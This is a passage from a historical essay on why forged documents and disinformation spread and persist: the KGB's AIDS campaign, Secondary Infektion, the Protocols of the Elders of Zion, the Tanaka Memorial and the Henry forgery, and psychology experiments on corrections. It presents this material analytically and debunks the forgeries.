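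The *Sunday Express* in London published an interview with Segal on 26 October. Lilli Segal thought the interview had more effect than anything else, and described an endless queue of foreign journalists within a fortnight. On 30 March 1987 Dan Rather, then the leading American television news presenter, reported the accusation on the *CBS Evening News* without a reply from the US government. The State Department listed 13 stories for 1985, 49 for 1986 and 92 for the first seven months of 1987. American officials were also looking harder by then, so the real growth may have been less steep.

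Moscow soon dropped the story. The Active Measures Working Group, a US government body that tracked such operations, had publicised it, and in October 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz complained about it to Mikhail Gorbachev in person. A week later *Izvestia*, the Soviet government's newspaper, printed a disavowal by two Soviet scientists. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted that KGB offices had fabricated the articles.

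### What changed between 1983 and 1986

The most obvious difference was the source. Nobody could interview the anonymous anthropologist of 1983, but Segal was a named source with a title, and the *Sunday Express* telephoned him three times. He also seemed to believe what he was saying, and he kept defending it after East Germany and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

The audience was also different. *Patriot* warned Indian readers about a disease that, according to its own headline, had not yet reached India. By 1986 several African countries had serious epidemics, and Western scientists were arguing, correctly but on thin evidence at the time, that the virus had passed to people from other primates in Africa. Selvage explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* that many Africans took this as an attempt to blame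 them. The Segals offered an alternative that looked scientific. The reviewer in Zimbabwe clearly wanted it to be true, but acknowledged that time would tell whether the research was sound.

The campaign was also better organised. The KGB had help from allied intelligence services and the Soviet press agency Novosti, and at Harare it could reach politicians and reporters from dozens of countries in one place.

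These changes came within about a year of each other, so a single comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. The timing does suggest that organisation alone was not enough. The KGB was already pushing the story in the autumn of 1985, with modest results, and coverage rose sharply only after the Segals' work reached Harare and London. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's articles and brochures had become widely known and made an impression in Africa. But the epidemic was also growing, so the story might have found a larger audience in 1986 even with a less convincing professor.

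Segal's paper was a real scientist's bad argument, published under his own name, and on the available evidence it was not a forgery. The *Patriot* letter, which probably was a forgery, had most of its effect two years after it was published, when Soviet journalists cited it.

The KGB had also picked a story that other people were already telling. In 1983 some gay Americans suspected the government of making the virus to kill them. The same year two brothers in California, Robert and Theodore Strecker, began developing a theory that scientists had built it from animal viruses. In January 1985 a Green member of the West German parliament suggested that it came from a laboratory accident. Black Americans had particular reason to suspect the government. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in Black sharecroppers around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating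 them effectively, even after penicillin became available.

According to Selvage, the KGB contributed the location, Fort Detrick. He and Nehring treat any mention of it as a sign of at least indirect KGB influence. This sign is useful but imperfect, because Fort Detrick had been the centre of American research on biological weapons and someone with no Soviet source could have thought of it. Followers of Lyndon LaRouche, who repeatedly ran for American president, even told a version in which Soviet infiltrators had made the virus there. Selvage thinks that LaRouche's organisation and the KGB borrowed from each other.

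### How many people believed it

Surveys found that many people believed the general idea years after the campaign ended. In a study published in 1999, Elizabeth Klonoff and Hope Landrine questioned 520 Black adults in southern California. Of these, 27% thought AIDS was a government conspiracy against Black people, and another 23% were undecided. Belief was more common among college-educated men who had experienced a lot of racial discrimination. In 2002 and 2003, Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44 across the United States by telephone. Nearly half thought that HIV was man-made, more than a quarter that a government laboratory had produced AIDS, and 12% that the CIA had created and spread it. Between 2010 and 2012, Robert Hogg and colleagues surveyed 830 people aged 14 to 19 in Soweto, South Africa. About one in five agreed with at least one conspiracy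 theory about where HIV came from.

It is hard to say how much of this belief the KGB caused. No comparable survey exists from before July 1983, and these questions covered government conspiracies in general, so they measured belief in older American rumours as well as the Soviet story. The California result also suggests that experience of discrimination is a reason for belief. The Soweto teenagers were all born after Moscow had abandoned the story, and heard it from a more local source.

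The beliefs may do harm. The economist Nicoli Nattrass, whom Selvage and Nehring quote, reports that in the United States and South Africa believers are more likely to have risky sex and less likely to take an HIV test or stick to their treatment. This is a correlation, and a general distrust of doctors could cause both the beliefs and the behaviour.

The deaths most often blamed on the campaign occurred in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki, who governed from 1999 to 2008, rejected mainstream AIDS science, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. In The MIT Press Reader, Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to up to 300,000 additional deaths. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard calculated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people treated with the number the government could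 reasonably have treated.

That calculation estimates the deaths caused by the delay, whatever the reason for it. To blame the KGB for those deaths, one would have to show that the Fort Detrick story shaped Mbeki's policy and that he would not have adopted the policy without it. Selvage says that Mbeki and his health minister found the story on the internet, among other conspiracy theories, and came to believe it. But Mbeki was best known for doubting that HIV caused AIDS, an idea he took from dissident scientists such as the American Peter Duesberg. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the Fort Detrick story, in which a weapons laboratory built the virus that causes AIDS. The campaign may have added to the distrust behind Mbeki's policy, but nobody has shown that it added a particular number of deaths.

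### How much the Stasi contributed

Selvage judges the operation remarkably effective, more so than the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had expected. Geissler and Sprinkle conclude that the story was not a Stasi success. The judgements differ partly because Selvage considers how far the story spread, while Geissler and Sprinkle consider how much the East Germans contributed to that spread. All three agree that the KGB promoted the story and that it spread widely.

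The real disagreement is about Segal. Boghardt (2009), in *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, gave the Stasi a large part in recruiting him and supplying him with material, and relied heavily on former East German officials. Geissler and Sprinkle found no Stasi document mentioning the story before 1986. The files they did find show officers trying to work out how Segal's paper had reached California. In September 1986 Kurt Hager, the member of the East German leadership responsible for science, ruled that the country's official media should not publish the theory. (Geissler was not a neutral observer. He was an East German molecular biologist who had argued against Segal at the time.)

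Selvage and Nehring have evidence on the other side. The Stasi registered an operation called "Denver" on 17 July 1986, more than a month before the Harare summit. In September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram, an officer had opened a file on protecting AIDS and genetics researchers, which apparently included the Segals. The Stasi also advised Segal on his study at least once before the summit. The lack of earlier documents proves little, because the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed or lost about 90% of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the one on Denver.

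Geissler and Sprinkle also asked East German journalists and diplomats who had been in Harare, and none of them remembered any brochure. But Selvage owns a copy, so their failure to remember it is weak evidence about who handed it out. *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, Geissler and Sprinkle's later paper on the dispute, again gives the leading roles to the KGB and Segal. On the surviving evidence, the Stasi probably helped with copying and introductions, but there is no good reason to think it gave Segal his ideas.

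Even the operation's usual name, "Operation Infektion", is doubtful. The name comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in the Stasi's disinformation department whose own office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring never found the word used for the campaign in East German or Bulgarian files.

### Why operators overstate their success

Several other well-known claims about the campaign also come from Bohnsack, and independent evidence often contradicts them. He told Boghardt that the Harare summit's final report had included Segal's theses, but the movement's declarations did not mention AIDS until 1998. He was sure that two supposed CIA men who visited the Segals in 1986 were Stasi officers in disguise, sent to boost the professor's confidence. But when Geissler and Sprinkle wrote to John Koenig, by then the American ambassador to Cyprus, he confirmed that he had been one of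 the visitors while a young diplomat at the embassy in East Berlin.

In 1992 Bohnsack and another former officer, Herbert Brehmer, published a book in which they took credit for planting the story in a bestselling novel by Johannes Mario Simmel. They wrote that someone in the East German leadership had called this a masterpiece. But in the novel, a scientist explains that there is no indication that the AIDS virus escaped from a laboratory. Bohnsack and Brehmer also presented an interview with Segal in the West Berlin newspaper *taz* as part of their campaign. The interviewer was Stefan Heym, a dissident writer, and the Stasi found out about his project by spying on him. He went to *taz* only after four more prominent publications had turned him down.

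Some of this may be ordinary vanity, but an intelligence service gives its officers reasons to exaggerate while they are still in the job. They can collect press cuttings to show that a story appeared, but usually cannot tell whether their own work put it there. Their superiors cannot easily check because the work is secret, and both officers and superiors benefit from a good annual report. In September 1986 a Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that his service had coordinated its AIDS operation with East Germany's health officials. Geissler and Sprinkle found no trace of this coordination in the health ministry's files. In 1987 the KGB reported that the story had spread widely "as a result of our joint efforts". It had spread widely, but the KGB could not know how much of that would have happened anyway.

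Other people had reasons to believe the boasts. Geissler and Sprinkle argue that remembering the Stasi as all-powerful suited East Germans who had cooperated with it, since nobody could then blame them for giving in. A formidable opponent also made the work of officials assigned to expose Soviet operations look more important.

### Secondary Infektion

Outsiders have no internal reports from Secondary Infektion, a later Russian operation named after the mistaken codename, so they have had to judge it by what they could see online. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) at the network-analysis company Graphika traced at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms, from January 2014 to early 2020. They found more than 250 suspected forgeries, most often letters in the names of Western and Ukrainian officials. Facebook had linked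 the first accounts to Russia in 2019, but investigators had not established which organisation ran them.

Almost none of this material reached a noticeable audience. The operators normally created an account, posted one article and then abandoned the account. In June 2016, for example, they opened a Reddit account and within 14 minutes used it to post a forged letter about a Ukrainian candidate for UN Secretary-General. This made the operation hard to trace, but it meant that every story came from a stranger with no followers. Some Reddit forums automatically deleted the posts because the accounts were too new. Readers who saw the stories sometimes laughed at them or called the posters Russian trolls.

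The forgeries were often poor. One misspelled the name of its supposed author, the Spanish foreign minister. Another, attributed to Jan-Olof Lind, the head of Sweden's defence research agency, was signed "Lindt". Letters attributed to American senators contained mistakes typical of Russian speakers.

A few stories spread a little further. One forged letter seemed to show Ukraine's parliamentary speaker lobbying for President Petro Poroshenko to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke shared the claim, and a Canadian conspiracy website treated the letter as genuine. The Russian state outlet Sputnik ran the story in three languages, and in two of them it mentioned that Ukraine had called the letter a fake. Nimmo and colleagues also mapped the followers of the operation's few long-lived Twitter accounts and of their main amplifiers. They found 6,027 accounts, about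 a quarter of them marketing accounts with no particular politics.

The one large success involved apparently genuine documents. In October 2019 the operators posted leaked papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States on Reddit, where few people noticed them. The papers seem to have gained attention only after someone emailed them to activists and the Labour Party. Jeremy Corbyn, the party's leader, then presented them to the press during the general election campaign.

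Nimmo and colleagues could not explain why the operators kept going for six years with such poor results. They suggested, among other possibilities, that the operators had to meet production quotas. If so, 2,500 items on 300 platforms may have looked like a success in Moscow. In *Operation Secondary Infektion Continues Targeting Democratic Institutions and Regional Geopolitics* (2021), Recorded Future found the operation still running at a lower intensity and judged it highly unlikely to have affected the 2020 American election.

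These measurements could have missed something, because platforms had deleted part of the material and counts of shares and likes do not cover private messages. A forgery can also lie unused for years. In 1984 the *Patriot* letter would have looked like a complete failure, but the KGB later found a use for it. The letter was worth citing because it had a newspaper's name attached, though, and a post from an account that existed for 14 minutes is much less useful as a source.

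### Four conditions, five cases

Some of these stories may have spread because they fit a real grievance or suspicion, a respected intermediary passed them on, the facts were hard to check, and people with their own motives repeated them. The table applies these four conditions to the AIDS story, to Secondary Infektion's forgeries, and to the Zinoviev letter and the Niger papers, two forged state papers that reached voters and governments.

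| Case | Fits a grievance or suspicion | Respected intermediary | Hard to check | Repeated for others' own motives | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patriot* letter, 1983 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Very little |
| AIDS story, 1986–87 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most readers | Yes | Worldwide |
| Secondary Infektion forgeries | Often | No | Often not | Rarely | Very little |
| Zinoviev letter | Yes | Yes | Yes, for voters | Yes | All of Britain |
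| Niger papers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Several governments |

Matching an existing grievance or suspicion is the only factor present, at least roughly, in all five cases. It may be necessary, but it cannot explain why three stories spread and two did not, because the two that failed also had it. Indian readers were already suspicious of America and Pakistan in 1983, and Secondary Infektion's operators posted anti-migrant stories on anti-migrant pages.

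All three campaigns that spread had an intermediary whom the audience respected, and the two that failed did not. Virologists thought little of Segal, but newspaper readers respected him as a professor. The British trade papers also suggest that such an intermediary matters. The same operators posted them by the same methods, but the papers did not spread until a party leader presented them publicly, although it also helped that they were apparently real.

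The stories that spread were also repeated by people with their own motives. African editors wanted an answer to Western scientists, Conservative newspapers wanted to beat Labour, and American officials wanted a case against Iraq. But this repetition explains less than it seems to, because a story that many people repeat has by definition spread. An intermediary's standing, by contrast, can be observed before the story spreads.

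Forgeries could spread even when their claims were easy to check. The Niger papers were, yet they influenced intelligence reports for more than a year because hardly anyone tried to check them. Difficulty of checking may matter more for how long a forgery lasts than for whether it spreads. The forged Howard letters of 1996 became national news in Australia at once and were discredited almost as quickly.

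## Why did proof of forgery fail to end its influence?

People still publish and believe *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* more than a century after it was proved to be a forgery. It purports to be the minutes of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to take over the world. Its compiler copied much of it from a French political satire, as anyone with both books has been able to see since 1921, so difficulty of checking cannot explain its lasting influence. Some people also kept defending a forged letter in the Dreyfus affair and a supposed Japanese plan of conquest after both were exposed, though for partly different reasons.

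### From St Petersburg to London

Pavel Krushevan first printed the text in 1903 as a serial in his St Petersburg newspaper, *Znamya*. Earlier that year, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An Antisemitic Conspiracy*, articles in another of his newspapers had helped incite a pogrom in Kishinev. In 1905 Sergei Nilus, a religious writer, added the text as an appendix to a book about the coming of the Antichrist. A Czech translation appeared in 1906, but few people outside Russia took notice.

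That changed after the revolutions of 1917. Refugees from the Bolsheviks carried copies west, and some thought the text had foretold what happened to their country. One refugee gave a copy to a Berlin publisher in February 1919. The German translation reached its eighth edition by 1923, as Fink (2020) notes in *The importance of conspiracy theory in extremist ideology and propaganda*. Other exiles reportedly tried twice to extort money from Jewish organisations by offering to destroy the "evidence". An English edition, *The Jewish Peril*, came out in early 1920. Lyons (2021), in *The Protocols of Zion and the roots of a racist forgery*, counts 18 articles on the supposed plot in London's *Morning Post*. In the United States, Henry Ford's newspaper serialised an American version, which publishers translated into at least 16 languages.

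On 8 May 1920 *The Times* called for an inquiry into the *Protocols*. Its editorial writer accepted that the text might be a forgery, but asked where, in that case, its "uncanny note of prophecy" came from. A week later *The Spectator* called the text brilliant in its depravity. History Today's *A Racist Forgery is Revealed* describes both papers as more credulous than sceptical.

The text seemed prophetic because it contains a great many predictions, and readers in 1920 noticed the ones that seemed to fit the Russian Revolution. They passed over the others, such as a plan to dig underground railways beneath the capitals of Europe (London had had one since 1863) and use them to blow the cities up.

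### What Graves proved

Philip Graves, the *Times* correspondent in Constantinople, showed where the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* came from in three articles published from 16 to 18 August 1921. A Russian exile had bought some old books from a former member of the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, and recognised passages from the *Protocols* in one of them, Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu* (1864). Joly's book does not mention Jews. Joly, a Paris lawyer, wrote it to attack Napoleon III, and in it Machiavelli explains how a modern ruler can keep elections, courts and newspapers while taking all the power for himself. The French authorities sent Joly to prison for it.

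Graves printed passages from the two works side by side. The compiler of the *Protocols* had taken the cynical advice from Machiavelli's speeches and attributed it to the Elders. The historian Norman Cohn counted more than 160 borrowed passages in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967). They make up about two-fifths of the text, and nearly all appear in the same order as in Joly.

Two writers working independently do not produce 160 matching passages in the same order, though they may share an idea or occasionally a phrase. One text must therefore derive from the other, or both from a common source. Joly's French satire was in print more than thirty years before the first Zionist Congress of 1897, where many promoters of the *Protocols* claimed the meetings took place. Genuine minutes of those meetings could match the satire only if the speakers had recited passages from it.

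Graves's informant, Mikhail Raslovlev, was a monarchist whose name stayed secret until 1977, and we have only his word for how he noticed the copying. But the proof does not depend on his honesty or anyone else's, because readers can compare the two books themselves.

The British journalist Lucien Wolf had already found a second source in 1920, a chapter of the German novel *Biarritz* (1868) in which Jewish leaders meet secretly in a Prague cemetery.

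Graves's articles did have an effect. *The Times* reprinted them as a one-shilling pamphlet, *The Truth About "The Protocols"* (1921). The Spectator (1921), which had discussed the text at length a year earlier, called most of it shameless plagiarism on 20 August. Fink calls the exposure a serious blow to the text's credibility, at least in the English-speaking world. In Britain, its supporters were then mainly small antisemitic groups, one of which kept it in print for decades. Fear of revolution was also fading by then, so the articles may not fully explain the text's decline.

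Some readers were unmoved by the discovery. One of them, in a letter to The Spectator printed on 27 August, *The "Protocols"* (1921), called it most interesting but thought it explained nothing. The correspondent argued that the *Protocols* were obviously a compilation, so further resemblances were to be expected.

### The story of the secret police

The comparison with Joly could not show who had done the copying. Laqueur (2017), in *The Many Lives of "The Protocols of the Elders of Zion"*, is certain that the text is a forgery but thinks its author will probably never be known. But many of the text's opponents wanted a culprit, and they settled on Pyotr Rachkovsky, who ran the Okhrana's foreign branch from Paris.

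Hagemeister (2008), in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, traces this account to two witnesses who came forward in 1921. Catherine Radziwill, a Russian princess with convictions for fraud and forgery, said that one of Rachkovsky's agents had shown her the newly finished manuscript in Paris in the winter of 1904–05. She evidently did not know that Krushevan had printed the text in 1903. Alexandre du Chayla, a French count, then said that Nilus had shown him the same manuscript at a Russian monastery in 1909. His story matched parts of hers but left out her most obvious mistakes. Du Chayla had written in 1913 in support of the charge that Mendel Beilis, a Jew in Kiev, had committed a ritual murder. He now bargained with Jewish organisations over the price of his testimony.

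Du Chayla's story became the official one in a Swiss courtroom. In June 1933, members of the far-right National Front distributed the *Protocols* at a meeting in Bern, and two Jewish organisations sued. They cared more about the text than the defendants, and hoped that exposing it as a forgery would counteract its impact, according to YIVO's *"The Protocols of the Elders of Zion" in Court* (2024). The plaintiffs agreed among themselves to keep closely to du Chayla's account, and he charged 4,000 Swiss francs to appear.

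Boris Nikolaevsky, a historian of the tsarist police who helped to coordinate the case, did not believe the account. In a confidential letter of 1937 he wrote that his research had convinced him that Rachkovsky could have had nothing to do with the *Protocols*. Much later he explained that he had not presented this at the trial because doing so would have betrayed the other Russian experts and disrupted the campaign against Hitler. He also called du Chayla a "swindler", but he wrote that in 1964, so it is weak evidence of what he thought during the trial. The correspondence between the plaintiffs and their experts is better evidence, and Hagemeister found a good deal of doubt in it about the star witness.

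The story continued to circulate despite these doubts. Cohn's wife, Vera, agreed with Nikolaevsky that du Chayla was a swindler, but thought his account too picturesque to leave out, and it went into *Warrant for Genocide*. In 1999 newspapers around the world reported that a Russian historian had identified the author as Matvei Golovinsky, the agent Radziwill had already named in 1921. Some scholars suspect Krushevan instead, *History Today* still gives the Okhrana as the likely origin, and nobody has produced evidence that settles the matter.

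Hagemeister calls the result a countermyth, in which sinister police agents replace sinister Jews. The plaintiffs understandably accepted a doubtful ally against the Nazis in 1934, but they took an unnecessary risk, because Joly's book alone was enough to prove the forgery. If the defence had obtained the plaintiffs' letters, it could have badly embarrassed them on a point irrelevant to whether the text was forged.

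Schlottmann's *Out of the Archives* describes weeks of testimony and several expert reports before the judge declared the *Protocols* a forgery and "ridiculous nonsense" on 14 May 1935. He fined one defendant 50 francs and another 20. In November 1937 an appeal court acquitted both men because the law against trashy literature applied to obscene publications and not to political ones. The appeal judges did not find the text genuine.

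### Belief in the claim without the document

Many Nazi leaders already agreed that the text was a forgery. In 1924 Joseph Goebbels, the future propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that he thought so too, yet he believed in its "inner, but not the factual, truth". Bytwerk (2015), in *Believing in "inner Truth"*, finds that most leading Nazis took this view. They were already convinced of a Jewish conspiracy and found the book useful for convincing others, and they held that its authorship did not matter if it expressed an inner truth.

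The evidence is mixed on whether Hitler believed the text. The Holocaust Memorial Museum counts him among the leaders who knew that it was not factual, but Goebbels wrote in his diary in May 1943 that Hitler considered it absolutely genuine.

Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologist, was more evasive. Fink quotes a 1923 text in which he wrote that nobody could prove conclusively whether the *Protocols* were authentic or forged, and that other documents had the same meaning anyway. In an earlier book, he mentioned the "contested" *Protocols* only in passing before moving on to Jacob Schiff, an American Jewish banker. Schiff had helped finance Japan's war against Russia in 1904–05 because he was angry at the tsar's treatment of Jews. He was also an anti-communist who had refused for years to do business with the Russian government, which is nearly the opposite of what the conspiracy theory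 required.

Rosenberg had blamed Jews for the Russian Revolution since 1918, and Fink sees no good evidence that he had read the *Protocols* by then. Because his belief had not come from the *Protocols*, Graves could not end it by discrediting them.

The argument from inner truth starts from the sound point that a claim can be true even if somebody forges evidence for it, as Lord Butler's committee held about Iraq and uranium. But anyone who argues like this has to discard the forgery and judge the claim on the remaining evidence. The Nazis kept using the forgery and treated its match with their beliefs as support for both, although a forger naturally writes what the intended readers already suspect. Somebody could have written the *Protocols* just as easily whether or not a Jewish conspiracy existed, so the text's existence is no evidence either way.

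### Exposure as part of the plot

In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler complained that the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper that antisemites regarded as Jewish, kept calling the *Protocols* a forgery. He took this as the best proof that they were authentic. Presumably he would not have changed his mind if the newspaper had endorsed or ignored them. Someone who treats every denial as proof of guilt has no way to find out that the accusation is false.

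The Nazi Party's publishing house applied the same reasoning to the Bern trial in the preface to its 1938 edition, translated in Calvin University's *Introduction to 1938 Nazi edition of The Protocols*. The writer presented the lawsuit as an attack on Germany by world Jewry, the small fines as a sign that the judge had doubts, and the acquittals as a victory for truth, although the defendants had won on a narrow point of law. He then argued that only historians could determine where the text came from, and that they would need archives in Soviet Russia, which he said Jews controlled. Readers who accepted this would not expect to see any proof of forgery that they could trust.

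The plaintiffs had unintentionally helped their opponents. To win such a trial, they had to organise an international case, pay for witnesses and seek publicity, and all of this looked like coordination to readers who already believed in a conspiracy. They had also chosen a law that did not fit the case. The acquittals let the Nazis report a real legal defeat for the Jews.

### Readers who never meet the proof

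Graves published his findings in an English newspaper, but the *Protocols* also circulated in other languages, including Japanese by 1920 and Arabic by 1925. Publishers who wanted readers to believe the text had no reason to mention Joly. In 1943 the German authorities issued editions in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian for the occupied east, where few readers probably knew about Graves's articles in *The Times* or the Bern verdict.

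Publishers have kept adapting the text to current events. Newer editions blame Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who finds one online sees what looks like a comment on the present, with no hint that its main source is a satire on Napoleon III. Some countries have put the *Protocols* in school textbooks, and Hamas cited them as an authority in its 1988 covenant. Opponents have had to repeat the exposure. In 1964, 43 years after Graves exposed the forgery, a US Senate subcommittee issued a report calling the text a "vicious hoax".

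In Germany, though, ordinary people could have found the proof. The journalist Benjamin Segel published a detailed refutation in German in 1924, nine years before Hitler took power, and the Nazi leaders plainly knew of the objections. According to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, most Germans probably never read the *Protocols* and learned its claims from newspapers and other propaganda. Evidence that someone had copied chapter after chapter from Joly would have discredited a book these people had not read.

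No one knows how many believers in any country ever came across the proof of forgery. Laboratory experiments on corrections cannot measure this, because all their participants are shown a correction.

### Sponsors who find a forgery useful

The forgery also stayed in circulation because publishers kept printing it. The Nazi Party's publisher acquired the rights to a German translation in 1929, eight years after Graves's articles, and the 1938 edition was the 22nd. Bytwerk could not establish how many copies were printed but thinks the number must have been in the millions. Henry Ford apologised for his version in 1927, under pressure from a libel suit, and asked for its withdrawal, but his German publisher kept selling it.

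Governments with a real enemy backed the Tanaka Memorial. It is supposedly a secret report from July 1927 in which the Japanese prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, gave the emperor a plan to take Manchuria and Mongolia, then China, and eventually the world. A magazine in Nanjing published it in Chinese in December 1929. Nobody has found a Japanese original, and the text contains mistakes that a Japanese prime minister is unlikely to have made. In one passage, the elder statesman Yamagata Aritomo discusses how to respond to the Nine-Power Treaty of February 1922, although he died five days before the powers signed it.

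Japanese diplomats protested that the Tanaka Memorial was a forgery, and they were almost certainly right. But in September 1931 the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, the first step in the plan the memorial described. When Japan's delegate to the League of Nations challenged his Chinese counterpart, Wellington Koo, to prove that the memorial was genuine, Koo replied in effect that the best proof was the situation in Manchuria. Communist publications spread the text in the 1930s, and during the Second World War the US government's film *The Battle of China* presented it to American audiences as Japan's plan for conquest.

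Koo's argument has the same form as the Nazi one, but he had much better evidence. Any foreign correspondent could confirm that Japanese soldiers were in Manchuria, while the Elders of Zion had never existed. A diplomat could have made the case against Japan without the memorial, and citing it misled people about how Japan had come to invade. Officers in Manchuria had staged the 1931 incident without the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo, which is hard to reconcile with a master plan that the prime minister had drawn up four years earlier.

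### The Henry forgery

In the Dreyfus affair, the forger was defending a decision the army had already made. In December 1894 a French court-martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish artillery officer, of passing secrets to Germany. The judges relied on an unsigned note in handwriting that some experts thought was his, and on a secret file that his lawyer never saw. In 1896 Georges Picquart, the new head of army intelligence, realised that the note was in the handwriting of another officer, Ferdinand Walsin Esterhazy.

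That autumn Picquart's subordinate, Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, produced new evidence against Dreyfus. Henry took a heading and a signature from genuine letters that the Italian military attaché had sent to his German colleague, and joined them to a message of his own that named Dreyfus. On 7 July 1898 the war minister, Godefroy Cavaignac, read the message to the Chamber of Deputies as proof of guilt. The deputies voted without opposition to post his speech in every commune in France. Two days later Picquart wrote to the prime minister, offering to show that the letter was a forgery, and was in prison within the week.

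The army itself discovered the forgery. In August Captain Louis Cuignet was going through the file for Cavaignac by lamplight when he noticed that the paper's ruled lines were one colour at the top and bottom and another in the middle. Henry confessed to Cavaignac on 30 August. The next day guards found him dead in his cell with his throat cut, apparently a suicide.

Cavaignac resigned, but he still thought Dreyfus was guilty. He could truthfully say that the forged letter, written in 1896, had played no part in the 1894 verdict. He had not made that distinction in July, when he used the letter to try to silence doubters.

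The royalist writer Charles Maurras praised Henry for forging the letter in the public interest. Defenders of the army suggested that it stood in for genuine evidence too dangerous to publish. This defence was more durable than "inner truth" because it claimed that actual papers existed, and nobody outside the army could look for them.

In December the antisemitic newspaper *La Libre Parole* started a fund for Henry's widow so that she could sue Joseph Reinach, a supporter of Dreyfus who had accused her husband of treason. About 25,000 people gave some 131,000 francs in a month, and many sent messages of hatred for Jews with the money. The donors were a small part of the French public, and some may have given out of pity for a widow with a child, but they all gave after the confession.

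France's highest appeal court annulled Dreyfus's original conviction in June 1899 and ordered a new court-martial, which met at Rennes. On 9 September its seven judges, all army officers, convicted him again by five votes to two, but they found "extenuating circumstances" and reduced his sentence from life to ten years. To acquit him, they would have had to accept that a former war minister, who testified before them, had sent an innocent man to Devil's Island, and that much of the general staff had worked to keep him there. They did not explain their votes, so it is only an inference that this influenced them, but finding extenuating circumstances for treason was odd and suggests that at least some of the five were uneasy. The president pardoned Dreyfus ten days later.

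Even so, the exposure of Henry's letter probably saved Dreyfus. Successive governments had refused to reopen the case, but less than a month after Henry's confession the cabinet sent it to the appeal court. By then the chief of the general staff had resigned and Esterhazy had fled the country. In July 1906 the same court annulled the Rennes verdict and cleared Dreyfus completely, and the army took him back as a major. The court's judges were civilians, so they could admit the mistake without condemning their own commanders.

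## What do experiments show about belief after a correction?

In psychology experiments, people read about invented events and mostly accept a correction when they see one, yet the false information often still affects their reasoning (the continued influence effect). These participants usually have no strong reason to reject the correction, unlike the Nazi leaders and French officers who dismissed proof of forgery.

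### A fire in a warehouse

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, used a warehouse fire story that many later researchers have borrowed. Participants read it as a series of short messages. An early message reported that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. The researchers then asked questions, such as what could have caused the explosions, and counted the answers that relied on the flammable materials.

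A full experiment has three groups. One reads the claim and the correction, another reads only the claim, and a control group reads neither. Suppose that people who read only the claim blame the flammable materials in six answers out of ten, the control group does so in one, and the corrected group in three. The correction has removed three of the five extra answers, and the two that remain are the continued influence effect. If the corrected group gave seven such answers, the correction would have backfired. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, the corrected group typically ends up between the other two.

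Forgetting cannot be the whole reason, because *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that even people who demonstrably remember the correction keep relying on the false claim. In an earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert describe the explanation researchers had favoured until then, which was that readers draw conclusions from the false claim before the correction arrives and cannot find and revise them all afterwards. If so, an immediate correction should work better, since readers have had little time to conclude anything. But in the 1994 experiments, people who got the correction immediately relied on the false claim as often as people who got it later in the story.

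### How much influence remains

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show that a false claim keeps some influence on average after it is corrected, but their estimates of how much vary widely. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, just large enough to be statistically significant. If we picked at random one person who had read a false claim and its correction, and one who had never read the claim, the first would lean further toward the claim about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if no influence remained.

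The earlier paper *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a far larger effect among 6,878 participants. People who had read a claim and then its correction still believed the claim more than people who had never read it, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the corrected person would believe the claim more roughly 70 to 77 times in 100.

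Such averages can mislead partly because they combine very different experiments, as a dispute over false claims about science shows. In 2023 two members of the 2017 team, Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, reported that attempts to debunk such claims failed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from pooling two different quantities, the improvement that corrections produced and the false belief that remained. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

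When Simmons separated the effect of corrections from the false belief that remained after them, corrections had reduced false belief by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 remained. That suggests corrections removed a bit more than half of the false belief, but he warns readers not to cite even these averages because the studies behind them differ so much. Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had never claimed corrections had no effect. They added that only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities and that the published results looked biased. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail, and researchers who study persistence may not publish studies in which little false belief persisted. If so, both averages are probably too high.

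Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. Corrections were more effective when they fitted the audience's worldview or came from the same source as the false claim. The Zinoviev letter met all three unfavourable conditions: it appeared to have official backing, the press covered it heavily, and the rebuttal came late.

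### Why some influence remains

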